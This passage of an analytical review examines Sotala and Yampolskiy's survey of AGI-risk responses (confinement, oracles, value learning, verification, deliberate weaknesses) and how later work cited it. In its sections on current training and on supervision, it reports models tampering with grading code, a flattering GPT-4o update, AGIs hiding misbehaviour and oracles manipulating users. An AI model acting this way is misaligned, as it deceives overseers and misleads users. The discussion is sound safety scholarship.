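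Sotala and Yampolskiy still supported regulation, though they did not say which kind would be best. Many technologies are already subject to international rules, and they thought an AGI arms race would be one of the worst possible scenarios. An arms race is their main reason for wanting regulation, but also the main obstacle to it.

Sotala and Yampolskiy did not expect AGI regulation soon, because most academics did not see AGI as a serious threat, but they thought governments might increasingly regulate particular applications. Their example was high-frequency trading, which Germany passed a law on in 2013. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes much further. It bans some uses of AI and requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, which avoids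 the need to define AGI. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, which fits the survey's prediction that rules on applications would not extend to basic research. Governments have not adopted a treaty like the one Wilson proposed.

### Merge with machines

If people could improve themselves as fast as machines improved, AGIs would have no decisive advantage. Kurzweil expected people to do this in stages, first connecting their brains to computers, then using tiny robots in the brain to become more intelligent, and finally uploading their minds to run entirely as software.

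De Garis objected that the electronic part of such a hybrid would soon dwarf the biological part, leaving something hardly different from a pure AGI. Kurzweil himself had similarly said that connecting brains to computers would keep people competitive for only a couple of extra decades. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought that an extension that worked like the rest of the brain might preserve a person's values, while a very different program might replace them.

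Copying could also change the population of uploads. Hanson argued that employers would want to copy the best workers, and that some uploads would agree. If one upload in a thousand agreed, and its copies doubled in number every month, there would be 1,024 of them after ten months, more than the other 999. Most uploads would then be minds that did not object to being copied, or perhaps to being deleted as long as another copy remained.

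AGI might also arrive before uploading. Yudkowsky compared uploading to turning a living bird into a passenger aircraft while keeping it alive, which is much harder than learning aerodynamics and building a Boeing 747. As an analogy for the other side, Sotala and Yampolskiy suggested that someone who knows no architecture may find it easier to copy a sturdy house than to design one. Nobody knew how well people would have to understand intelligence to build AGI, so neither analogy settled which would come first.

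The authors thought uploading the most promising form of enhancement, but only as a way to gain time. If a research team became the first uploads and ran a hundred times faster than other people, it could do a century's work on AGI safety in a year. Such a team would have enormous power over everyone else, so its members would have to be extremely trustworthy. AGIs would probably overtake uploads eventually, because human brains did not evolve to be easy to modify.

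### Relinquish the technology

The oldest proposal may be to give up the technology altogether. In 1863 Butler called for "war to the death" against machines, before they could destroy humanity. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy suggested in *Wired* that people might have to abandon at least some aspects of AGI research, along with parts of genetics and nanotechnology.

The environmental writer Bill McKibben argued that societies had given up technologies before. He said China had given up seafaring in the 1400s, Japan had given up firearms in the 1600s, and Western countries had more recently given up the pesticide DDT, CFC refrigerants, and genetically modified crops. Sotala and Yampolskiy found these examples unconvincing. China now has a navy, Japan fought in the Second World War, and American farmers widely grow genetically modified crops. DDT and CFCs had reasonable substitutes,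 but AGI probably has none.

Some writers wanted to restrict hardware instead of research. Anthony Berglas proposed outlawing more powerful processors and destroying existing ones, but he later told Sotala and Yampolskiy that he no longer thought such restrictions could work. Gwern Branwen noted that progress in chips depends on a few expensive factories, which governments could regulate and nobody could build in secret. Regulating these factories seems a better idea than the survey's brief treatment suggests, because regulators would have something physical to inspect. In 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, although it did so to hold back a rival, not to stop AI everywhere.

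The sociologist James Hughes objected that a ban would only move the work to other countries, and that there would be no clear line between safe and dangerous AGI research. Sotala and Yampolskiy agreed that relinquishment has the same problems as regulation, but more severely. They knew of no case in which people had permanently given up a general technology with so many uses, and they rejected all relinquishment proposals as not viable.

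That verdict is convincing for a permanent ban, but the precedents are less relevant to a temporary one. Yueh-Hsuan Weng and colleagues had considered banning AGI either permanently or until people found a way to reconcile human and robot values. Sotala and Yampolskiy classified this idea as relinquishment. They classified Wilson's treaty as regulation, though it could also prohibit research temporarily. They were sympathetic to regulation and dismissed relinquishment, so their opinion of a temporary ban seems to depend on how they classified it.

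## Which designs for safe AGI did the survey cover and recommend?

A law requiring developers to build safe machines is of little use unless somebody knows how to build them. The rest of the survey covers technical proposals for doing so. A few restrict an AGI from outside, and many more concern its design and goals.

### Confinement and supervision

Confinement means running an AGI in a closed environment from which it cannot communicate without permission. Yampolskiy, who had tried to formalise the idea, ranked levels of confinement from unrestricted communication to none. He favoured a middle level at which people ask only "safe questions", which a human could eventually answer without a superintelligence. To save time, for instance, a researcher with two possible cures for cancer might ask which one to pursue first.

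Sotala and Yampolskiy valued confinement as a first line of defence. A team might develop AGI unexpectedly, without having invested in security, and its machine might still be limited enough for confinement to work. They suggested developing cheap, ready-made confinement software for such teams, although they worried that basic precautions would give people a false sense of security. The writers they reviewed generally agreed that external constraints might work for a while but would not hold a machine far more intelligent than people. A confined AGI is also less useful than a free one, so some developers would not confine theirs.

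AGIs could also supervise one another. Armstrong proposed a chain in which people check a system slightly more capable than themselves, that system checks a slightly more capable one, and so on up to a superintelligence. Goertzel and Pitt preferred a community of roughly equal AGIs that would stop any member that misbehaved. The supervisors in both schemes need good values, so Sotala and Yampolskiy regarded the schemes as ways of applying internal constraints rather than alternatives to them.

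### Machines that only answer questions

An Oracle AI is an AGI that only answers questions. Holden Karnofsky supported a version of this idea in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a LessWrong post explaining why the charity evaluator GiveWell did not recommend the institute. His "tool" would calculate what people asked for, much as Google Maps calculates a route, and leave the decisions to them.

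The difference between a tool and an agent is small. One suggestion in the LessWrong discussion *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* was that both can make a plan but only the agent carries it out. If that is the only difference, someone could turn a tool into an agent by connecting its output to something that acts.

Sotala and Yampolskiy expected people to let AI systems act without human approval, because in some fields anyone who insists on approval loses to a faster competitor. High-frequency trading programs already made decisions in fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each one. The operators of some missile defence systems had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan.

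Keeping a person in charge may also become a formality. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn had warned that doctors might come to automatically follow APACHE, a program that advises them. An oracle could also give bad advice or, if its goal was to answer as many questions as possible, manipulate people into asking easy ones. Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that oracles could be a useful stepping stone but were not a solution by themselves.

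### Rules and moral theories

An AGI that acts on its own needs safe motivations. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who wrote on machine ethics, used "top-down" for approaches in which designers build a machine to implement a stated moral theory. The best-known example is Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which require a robot to protect humans from harm, obey orders and preserve itself, in that order of priority. Asimov wrote several of his stories to show how the laws go wrong. The main objection is that the laws are too ambiguous to program, and that precise versions would often contradict each other. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) pointed out in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* that a machine forbidden to harm anyone cannot obey even that single rule if every option, including doing nothing, causes harm.

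Other writers started from philosophy. Several considered Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, the principle that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. All of them found it problematic as a goal for AGI, though one, Thomas Powers, remained hopeful. Goertzel first considered telling an AGI to maximise happiness, but saw problems with that. He added "growth", which he defined as an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe, and then "choice". There is no clear reason to think these three goals make a complete list.

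Classical utilitarianism aims for the most happiness and the least suffering. Muehlhauser and Helm thought that an immensely powerful machine that took this goal literally might create something like Yudkowsky's scenario of a solar system full of minds that repeat one pleasant experience. A machine told only to minimise human suffering might painlessly kill everyone. These examples show that a moral theory people find reasonable in ordinary life can be disastrous as a complete set of instructions, though they don't show that the theory is false.

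Sotala and Yampolskiy thought that Asimov's three laws were not viable, and that value learning was the only kind of top-down proposal that properly allowed for the complexity of human values.

### The machine that changes what people want

Sotala and Yampolskiy had warned that a machine told to satisfy people's preferences might change those preferences instead, even though this goal seems safer than maximising pleasure because people can prefer whatever they like. Muehlhauser and Helm thought such a machine could probably satisfy more desires by rewiring people to be content lying quietly on the ground than by building a utopia for them as they are.

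They gave two reasons. Some people's preferences are incoherent, so no possible world could satisfy them all, and different people's preferences also conflict. Suppose Ann and Bob each want to be the sole owner of the same house. As things stand, the machine can satisfy at most one of them, but it can satisfy both if it makes them want only to lie on the ground. The instruction to maximise satisfied preferences didn't specify that these had to be the preferences people started with.

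Value learning tries to avoid this by not fixing the goal in advance. Tim Freeman described an algorithm that watches how people behave, infers what they want, and tries to give it to them. Daniel Dewey proposed giving an AGI a range of possible accounts of human values, each with a probability. *Superintelligence 21*, a LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's book, explains that such an agent chooses the action with the highest expected value across these possibilities and has a reason to keep learning which one is right.

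Here is a simple example with invented numbers, in which the machine can either help people get what they want or rewire them.

| What people might really value | Probability | Value of helping | Value of rewiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting what they want now | 90% | 60 | 0 |
| Feeling satisfied, for whatever reason | 10% | 60 | 100 |

Helping has an expected value of 60. Rewiring has an expected value of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100, or 10, so the machine helps. It gains nothing by rewiring people, because it is trying to find out what they valued all along, and rewiring them doesn't change that.

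But this protection depends on the probabilities and values used. If the machine became more than 60% confident in the second account, it would start rewiring people. It would also do so at 10% confidence if rewiring were worth 1,000 instead of 100 under that account, since the expected value would then be 100. There is no agreed way to put rival accounts of value on a common scale.

Human behaviour is also poor evidence of what people value. People's desires change over time and are too inconsistent to fit a utility function. A drug addict may want the drug but wish they didn't, and a machine that learned only from the addict's behaviour would supply more of it.

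For this reason, some writers wanted AGIs to follow an idealised version of human wishes. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, "coherent extrapolated volition", an AGI would aim for what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", to the extent that their wishes converged. Such an AGI would presumably help the addict quit.

Sotala and Yampolskiy listed several difficulties with extrapolating people's wishes. On one reading, the AGI would have to model everyone on Earth and how their values would develop as they talked to each other and became wiser. That could take an enormous amount of computing, and the AGI would have to behave safely before it had finished. There may also be several valid ways to extrapolate, with no objective reason to choose one over another.

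Goertzel and Pitt proposed that AGIs and people work out the values together. They modelled this on a method used in South Africa as apartheid ended, in which people with opposing views explored possible futures until they found one that everybody could live with. Their approach would need far less computing, but it would be too slow if an AGI took control quickly, and in a large group anyone who stood to lose could block agreement.

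Despite these problems, Sotala and Yampolskiy considered value learning one of the most important approaches to work on. Muehlhauser and Helm, also at the institute, likewise recommended theories based on idealised preferences.

### Evolution, rewards and human-like minds

"Bottom-up" approaches let moral behaviour develop instead of specifying it. J. Storrs Hall looked for traits that would make AGIs treat people well and also survive competition among AGIs, such as guaranteed honesty and long planning horizons. The main objection is that the best evolutionary strategy is to appear cooperative and cheat when one can get away with it. Cooperation is also most beneficial between equals. Sotala and Yampolskiy cited research in which people who felt powerful placed less value on people with less power, and they doubted that Hall's approach could guarantee even human survival.

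Reinforcement learning rewards a machine for some actions and lets it work out how to earn more reward. Bill Hibbard proposed using it to give AGIs positive emotions towards people. Early machines would learn to recognise human happiness, and more advanced ones would treat that happiness as their reward. In an email exchange with Hibbard, Yudkowsky argued that the problem he was pointing out applied to this kind of training in general. Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky's examples involved only primitive systems, such as one that couldn't tell a human from a smiley.

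Hibbard later withdrew the proposal for a different reason. Even a machine that recognised happiness perfectly could earn more reward by altering people against their will to be as happy as possible. This is the preference problem with happiness in place of satisfied desires. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought reinforcement learning would be safe only while people could stop the machine from getting its reward in unwanted ways, and judged it unworkable for AGI.

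The survey considered machines that resemble people more promising. Wallach and Marcello Guarini had explored whether artificial neural networks could learn moral principles too complex to write as rules. Another idea was to use LIDA, a design by Stan Franklin based on a psychological theory of consciousness. Many small processes compete for the system's attention, and some of them could detect morally important facts.

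It is unclear how human-like such an AGI would have to be. A small difference might give it values that most people would hate, and even a close likeness might abuse power, as humans often do. One LessWrong reader of the survey objected that hormones, bodies and social life keep human minds stable, and that an AGI would lack these. Less human-like designs might also be more efficient and outcompete it. Sotala and Yampolskiy saw some promise in the approach, but considered it less safe than value learning done well.

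### A temporary guardian

Goertzel also proposed an "AGI Nanny", only somewhat more intelligent than people, which would watch the world for dangers and prevent anyone from building a more advanced AGI. It would control surveillance systems and a huge number of robots. After a fixed period, it would hand over power to a better-designed successor.

Sotala and Yampolskiy thought the nanny AI proposal had promise but might not work. The nanny's goals would need to be precise enough for it to stop other AGIs without harming people, and it was unclear whether these would be easier to specify than the goals of an unrestricted AGI. The proposal gains time for research only if people have already solved much of the problem.

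### Proving that a machine will keep its goals

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property. Yudkowsky wanted a self-improving AGI to prove, before each change to itself, that the change would preserve its goals. He explained why in the comments on *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a LessWrong post by Joshua Fox and Sotala. If each change carries an independent risk of corrupting the goals, the risks accumulate. With a one-in-a-million risk per change, the chance that the goals survive a million changes is about 37%, and the chance that they survive a billion is practically zero.

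The risks are not necessarily independent, because a machine that checks its work might catch an earlier error before making the next change. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest when nothing corrects mistakes, because a machine with corrupted goals would have no reason to restore the old ones.

The Gödel machine, a design associated with Jürgen Schmidhuber, relies entirely on proof. It rewrites part of itself only after proving that the rewrite serves its goals. But a proof applies to a real system only if its assumptions hold there. Cryptographers have proved many communication protocols secure, and attackers have then broken the actual systems because they did not work quite as the proofs assumed. Proofs can also be wrong. A research assistant in cryptography recalled a theorem from a major journal that turned out to be false when a student tried to implement it.

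Proving that a change preserves "respect for human values" would be much harder, and Sotala and Yampolskiy acknowledged that it might be impossible. They still wanted people to try, because they saw no other way to be highly confident that a system was safe.

### Deliberate weaknesses

The last group of designs gives an AGI motives that make it easier to control, without improving its values. One option is a high discount rate, which makes the machine care much more about the near future than the distant future. If each day's delay halves the value of a reward, a reward thirty days away is worth less than a billionth of the same reward today. The machine then has little reason to pursue long schemes. However, it can still reach a distant goal through a series of short steps, and it might ignore harm that appears later.

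Carl Shulman suggested giving AGIs goals that are easy to satisfy. If an AGI gets 99% of its maximum reward just for cooperating, and nothing if it rebels and fails, rebellion is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 99%. But the AGI would also have a motive to hide anything that people might interpret as misbehaviour.

Armstrong proposed making an AGI indifferent to a particular event, such as the detonation of explosives attached to its hardware, so that it would have no reason to prevent the event. Yueh-Hsuan Weng and colleagues wanted governments to write laws in a formal language that developers could program into robots. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought such built-in weaknesses were worth studying but should not be relied on alone, and they expected developers in an arms race to remove them.

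### What the authors recommended

For the medium term, Sotala and Yampolskiy favoured confinement, Oracle AI and motivational weaknesses, along with regulation and merging with machines. They hoped the first three would help a cautious team build safer AGIs, and perhaps use those to develop better ones. These technical measures would not stop a careless team elsewhere, but regulation might if it proved feasible, and uploading could buy time.

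For the long term, "Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk" favored AGIs that would be safe even when free to act. It ranked value learning first, as the most reliable approach if anyone could make it work. Human-like designs came second, because they seemed less reliable but possibly easier to build. Formal verification would support either approach.

This ordering makes sense given the survey's assumptions, but it relies most on the least developed proposals. The survey included no estimate of how long the medium-term measures would have to last, and no guidance on what people should do if value learning turned out to be impossible.

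### Is imperfect safety worth pursuing?

People discussing Fox and Sotala's post argued about these priorities more directly than anyone did in the comments on the survey. Fox and Sotala criticised the Singularity Institute for planning to develop a perfect theory of safe AGI and then build the machine before anyone else. They expected a team using messy, imperfect methods to build AGI first, and wanted safety measures for that team's machine too.

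They illustrated this with a choice between two strategies. One has a 10% chance of achieving complete safety. The other has a 40% chance of success, but success brings only a 40% chance of safety. The second strategy is better despite being imperfect, because its overall chance of safety is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

Yudkowsky thought the 40% figures were imaginary. He had seen many proposals whose inventors gave them a 40% chance of working, and he was sure they had no chance. In his view, only people who hold themselves to a higher standard look closely enough to find the flaws. He accepted tripwires and human monitoring as fallbacks that might reveal a failing design in time to abandon it, but not as the main strategy.

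Another reader defended using many layers of protection, each of which could fail. If three layers each have a 30% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that all three fail is 0.3³, or 2.7%. If they share a weakness that makes them always fail together, the chance is still 30%. Much of the disagreement was about whether layers protecting against a machine more intelligent than its designers would fail more independently or more together, and nobody had evidence to settle it.

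Fox and Sotala were right about how the field would develop. The leading systems of 2025 and 2026 did not come from a theory of safe AGI, and their developers rely on combinations of imperfect safety measures. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky's warning, which was about machines much more capable than people.

### How the recommendations compare with current training

Developers now usually train a leading model in stages. They first train a neural network to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, much of it written by people. They then train it on examples of good answers and improve it with reinforcement learning. Some of the reward comes from another model trained to predict which answers people prefer, and some comes from tasks that a computer can check automatically, such as mathematics problems. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described using such automatically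 checked tasks to train its R1 model.

One of the methods that Sotala and Yampolskiy judged unworkable is now standard. Their verdict concerned AGIs that could overpower their controllers, and nobody has tested it on such systems. But milder versions of the problem they described have appeared. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users excessively, and partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The same year, METR reported that some leading models had raised their scores by tampering with the code that graded them. In both cases, training had encouraged behaviour that earned a high score without doing what the developers wanted.

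Their first choice for the long term, value learning, has fared better, though in a weaker form. A model that learns people's preferences from their judgements is a kind of value learner, since nobody has to write the values down. Paul Christiano and Shane Legg, whose earlier ideas appear in the survey, co-wrote an influential 2017 paper on this kind of training. But the method learns which answers people approve of, which may not be what they would want on reflection. It is closer to an alternative that Christiano proposed in 2014, quoted in *Superintelligence 21*, in which an agent has no goals of its own and takes the action it expects a person to rate most highly.

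Developers have also returned to written rules. Anthropic and OpenAI publish long documents in ordinary English about how their models should behave, and use them to guide training. Ambiguity was a fatal flaw in Asimov's laws because a programmer would have had to remove all of it, but a language model can interpret a vague instruction roughly as a person would. This approach combines top-down principles with bottom-up learning, as Wallach and Allen had recommended.

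Current models are not human-like in the sense Sotala and Yampolskiy had in mind, because nobody copied their design from the brain. But they have learned a great deal about human values from human writing, and can easily explain why it would be wrong to rewire people to enjoy lying on the ground. Teaching a machine about human values therefore looks easier than it did in 2012. A model may still not act on what it has learned in situations unlike its training, so the survey's warning about machines that behave well only in tests still applies.

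Developers have followed the medium-term advice only in part. They routinely run models in restricted environments, at least while testing them. The first popular chatbots were close to oracles, but by 2025 companies were selling agents that could browse the web and run code, as Sotala and Yampolskiy had predicted. Published training methods make little use of deliberate motivational weaknesses, and nobody can formally prove what a large neural network values.

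Merging with machines looks furthest from being useful. In 2024, researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a working copy would require more than a wiring diagram. If AGI arrives near the dates forecasters now give, uploading will probably come too late to give the other measures more time.

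## What did later authors take from these papers?

Many later authors cited the three papers for a general claim, usually that people predict AI badly. Some reanalysed the database. Others sorted safety proposals much as the responses survey had, though they may not have taken the idea from it.

### Citing the papers as a warning

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They acknowledged that such predictions are "often not too accurate", citing the 2014 paper. They added that predictions tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so" no matter when one asks, with a footnote linking to the predictions database.

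Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people from four groups in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. The median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2040, and the medians for the separate groups ran from 2040 to 2050. In 2012, 2040 was 28 years away, close to the cluster of predictions that Müller and Bostrom had just warned about. The respondents may still have had good reasons for their dates, but the survey results don't show whether they did or were answering out of habit.

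This survey soon replaced the database as the usual source of dates. Bostrom used its results in *Superintelligence*, where he also called twenty years a "sweet spot" for people who predict radical change. Armstrong and Sotala had earlier explained the appeal of twenty years in much the same way. But Bostrom directed the institute where Armstrong worked, so he could have got the idea from them or they from him.

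*Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, Grace's guide to that part of the book, posted on LessWrong in September 2014, made much more use of the 2012 paper. It included the list of conditions under which experts do well or badly, the peak at around twenty years, and the failure to find the Maes-Garreau pattern. Since the list doesn't measure how much harder AI is to predict, Grace suggested starting from a rough idea of how well people predict in general and adjusting it downwards. She did not repeat the comparison of experts with non-experts, and less than two years later she found what was wrong with it.

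Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines*, relied on the same list. He had left the Singularity Institute's successor and was writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He concluded that people knew very little about when AI would arrive, and he gave a 70% chance that it would take roughly 10 to 120 years. Armstrong had given an 80% chance to a somewhat narrower range of 5 to 100 years.

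Muehlhauser also suggested a weaker version of the twenty-year claim. If people have no idea when a technology will arrive, 10 years may feel like the earliest reasonable answer, since nobody can see a clear path to it. Anything beyond 50 years may feel overconfident unless they have particular obstacles in mind. They would then keep choosing dates 10 to 50 years away, and the predicted dates would move later as time passed. This seems more plausible than the idea that predictors mainly want to look relevant, because it assumes only that they don't know when the technology will arrive.

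Sotala has also cited the 2012 paper for its theoretical argument. In a later book chapter, he and Yampolskiy cited it in a note on why experts get so little feedback on predictions about distant dates. They added that people might have forgotten a prediction by the time anyone could check it. None of these citations relies on the misread column, so the correction does not affect them.

### Returning to the data

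Muehlhauser used AI Impacts' edited version of the database in a 2016 study, *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* He had commissioned the original collection but was somewhat critical of it.

He sorted its 65 forecasts into four groups:

- 5 by the earliest AI scientists, from before 1971;
- 18 by a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, many of them on the same mailing lists;
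- 23 from the interviews that Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012;
- 29 others.

These add up to 75, not 65. Muehlhauser also wrote that the first three groups made up about 70% of the collection, which fits a total of 65, so "29" is probably a slip for 19.

The grouping matters because the 65 forecasts were not independent. The futurists had talked to each other for years. Kruel had asked his interviewees similar questions within a short period, so their answers resemble a single survey. Most of the interviews appeared on LessWrong, which the institute behind the database had created. Muehlhauser thought that people with different contacts, for instance in machine learning, might have found quite different forecasts, so he warned against drawing strong conclusions from any pattern in the collection. His warning applies to AI Impacts' comparisons as well as to those in the 2012 paper.

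He found only three individual predictions in the collection made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated from computing power. This seriously weakens the claim that AI has always been about twenty years away, because these three predictions are the only evidence for about two decades of that history.

Muehlhauser tracked down many of the original texts. A 1970 article by Brad Darrach in *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this. The article also misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Darrach is one of the predictors in the original database, so at least one of its few early entries comes from a very unreliable source.

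It is unclear whether another famous prediction, made by Herbert Simon in 1960, was about human-level AI. Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in some kinds of problem solving.

Müller and Bostrom's account of Michie's poll probably contains a copying error. It lists the results as percentages, but they add up to 62. Since 67 people took part, the figures are probably numbers of people. Read as percentages, they would mean that 18% expected human-level AI within twenty years, whereas Muehlhauser, who used a clearer 1973 presentation of the same poll, gives 27%.

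### A second reading of Dreyfus

Muehlhauser's study also adds another person's judgement of one of the 2014 paper's five cases, Dreyfus's 1965 critique. In the histories of AI he had read, some writers presented the critique as badly informed, while others, including Armstrong and colleagues, thought Dreyfus had been right about a good deal. Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, but after reading the original he decided that Dreyfus had been largely correct "for roughly the right reasons".

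Armstrong and colleagues thought a sensible reader in 1965 had good grounds to dismiss Dreyfus's arguments, but Muehlhauser guessed that he himself would have found them compelling, because they were clear and AI researchers had barely answered them. He admitted that he couldn't be sure, since he knew how the next fifty years had gone.

He also read Dreyfus more generously, and thought that when Dreyfus called something impossible for a digital computer, Dreyfus often meant a computer programmed with the symbolic methods of the time. If so, the success of neural networks on ordinary computers counts against Dreyfus's wording more than his argument.

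Dreyfus was not the only early sceptic. Shannon had signed the Dartmouth proposal, but by 1961 he was warning that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer. He thought machines clever enough to take over were a long way off. In the same discussion, McCarthy and Minsky tried and failed to persuade John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, to be more optimistic. The 2014 paper's contrast between overconfident insiders and a perceptive outsider is a little too simple, since at least one insider soon became quite cautious.

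### What happened to the withdrawn finding?

Grace's correction changed how her own organisation, AI Impacts, presents the comparison of experts with non-experts. AI Impacts still describes the comparison on its page about the accuracy of AI predictions, but warns that the finding is in doubt. It adds that even if the finding were correct, it would be only weak evidence that experts have no relevant expertise. When Muehlhauser updated his page on timelines, he listed the correction among his sources and did not use the comparison.

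The finding still circulates mainly because people copy the abstract of Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper, where it takes up half a sentence. The Future Skills Centre, a Canadian organisation, has the abstract on its website with no mention of the error, and a personal bibliography site also reproduces the abstract. These are catalogue entries, not new arguments based on the finding. But many people read only a paper's abstract, and this one still contains the claim that expert predictions are "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions".

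Readers can also come across the finding in the 2014 paper. Müller reprinted the paper in a collection of essays on the risks of AI before Grace found the error, so both printed versions still include the finding. A reader of either version has no particular reason to look up a 2016 blog post.

The claim that AI is always about twenty years away has spread further. In 2014, someone in an online discussion remembered the paper as mainly finding that *most* experts who made public predictions expected AI within 15 to 20 years. Wikipedia's article on artificial general intelligence has cited the paper for a bias towards predicting AI 16 to 26 years away. The article also included part of the correction, noting that critics had questioned how the paper identified experts.

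| Version | Claim |
|---|---|
| Count in the 2012 paper | 36% of 95 predictions were 16 to 25 years ahead |
| Abstract of the 2012 paper | Predictions 15 to 25 years ahead are the most common |
| Online discussion, 2014 | Most experts predicted AI in 15 to 20 years |
| Müller and Bostrom | Predictions cluster around 25 years ahead, whenever one asks |
| Wikipedia | Predictions are biased towards 16 to 26 years ahead |

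Only the first version makes clear that most predictions fell outside the range. Some of the others are still accurate, since a peak can exist without containing most of the data. But anyone who hears that predictions "cluster" at 25 years will probably imagine a much tighter pattern than Armstrong and Sotala found.

### The responses survey and its successor

Academics who reviewed AGI safety after 2015 could start from the responses survey. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) cited it as the earlier extensive survey of the field and wrote that the field had "grown significantly" since. They pointed readers to half a dozen newer research agendas and collections of problems, and thanked Sotala for his comments on their review.

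They arranged the technical work by problem instead of using the survey's three categories. The problems included how to give an AGI the right goals, how to make sure it keeps them, and whether it would let people correct a mistake. They then covered design ideas and public policy. This arrangement suits researchers looking for a problem to work on, while Sotala and Yampolskiy's categories are more helpful for readers who want to know whether governments, operators or designers would have to act.

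Sotala and Yampolskiy had judged reinforcement learning unworkable as a way to make AGI safe, but Everitt and colleagues later called it the most promising framework for building intelligent agents. Much of their review is about fixing its flaws. By then, researchers had real failures to study, such as a program that was trained to win a boat race but learned to go round in circles and crash into things because its designers had specified the reward slightly wrongly.

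Several of the survey's ideas reappear in the review in more developed forms. Value learning, the survey's first choice for the long term, had become a set of working techniques. In one, people compare short video clips of a program's behaviour, and the program learns a reward from their choices. Armstrong's proposal to make an AGI indifferent to a particular event had led to versions of standard learning algorithms that do not learn to prevent people from interrupting them. Encryption had become a possible tool for confinement, since it could keep an AGI's outputs unreadable until someone with the key chose to decrypt them.

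Later authors also proposed new weaknesses that could be deliberately built into an AGI. If an agent's reward at each step is always between −1 and 0, and ceasing to exist counts as 0, its best option is to stop existing, and it may destroy itself once it is clever enough to work out how. Everitt and colleagues describe this as a possible tripwire against an AGI that becomes superintelligent before people are ready.

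None of this shows that researchers got these ideas from the survey. Armstrong, for example, had published his proposal independently, and he co-wrote the later work on interruption. The survey's clearest contribution was to save Everitt and colleagues from covering the earlier literature again.

The timeline papers had less influence on the review's section about dates, which relies instead on expert surveys, including Müller and Bostrom's. Everitt and colleagues describe that one as a survey of 550 people, but this is roughly the number invited and more than three times the number who replied.

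Sotala and Yampolskiy kept their three categories when they reworked the survey for a 2017 book on the technological singularity. They added newer work, such as *Superintelligence* and Christiano's 2014 proposal, but their recommendations hardly changed.

### Did Bostrom borrow the categories?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom divided ways of controlling an AI into "capability control", which limits what it can do, and "motivation selection", which shapes what it wants. These categories overlap a lot with the survey's external and internal constraints. For example, locking an AI in a sealed environment is both capability control and an external constraint, and teaching it human values is both motivation selection and an internal constraint.

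The two schemes use different tests, though. Sotala and Yampolskiy asked whether a constraint came from outside the AGI or from its design, while Bostrom asked whether it affected the AI's abilities or its goals. The tests give different results when a designer deliberately makes an AI less intelligent. Bostrom counted this as capability control, but under the survey's definition it is an internal constraint because it is part of the design. Bostrom's two categories also don't cover laws and institutions, which he discussed elsewhere in the book.

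Bostrom's scheme and the survey's most likely both developed out of a small group of people who read each other's work, and neither needs to have come from the other. The survey's draft was public well before Bostrom's book appeared, but Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had already separated control of an AI's capabilities from control of its motivations in a 2012 paper on Oracle AI, which Sotala and Yampolskiy cite. Chalmers had distinguished internal from external constraints two years earlier.

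The same caution applies to more recent work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two lines of defence against an AI with the wrong goals. Developers try to train the model well, and they monitor it and restrict its access in case the training fails. These defences resemble the survey's internal and external constraints, but the distinction is obvious in any kind of safety engineering, where people try to build a reliable machine and also put a fence around it.

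Jiaming Ji and colleagues divided the field differently in their 2023 survey of AI alignment research. They separated the training of systems to have the right goals from checking and governing them afterwards. Their second category combines technical tests with government policy, which Sotala and Yampolskiy kept separate.

### Why citation counts would not settle this

A citation count would treat all these uses as equal. Everitt and colleagues' one-line acknowledgement of the survey would count as much as a study that relied on it throughout, or one that cited it only to disagree. Muehlhauser's reworking of the database would count no more than a passing reference to the claim that experts predict AI badly.

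Citation counts might miss some of the most important uses. Grace's correction and AI Impacts' dataset are web pages, which many citation indexes don't cover, and people can use the survey's categories without citing it. The counts could also include self-citations, such as those in Sotala and Yampolskiy's book chapter.

Citations of these papers are also hard to count because each paper exists in several versions. The Astrophysics Data System, an index of physics and astronomy papers, dates Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey to January 2015, while Everitt and colleagues list it under 2014. An index that treats the versions as separate works will undercount citations of each paper. A citation of the 2012 paper made after May 2016 could refer to the part about feedback, which still holds, or to the comparison that its authors withdrew.
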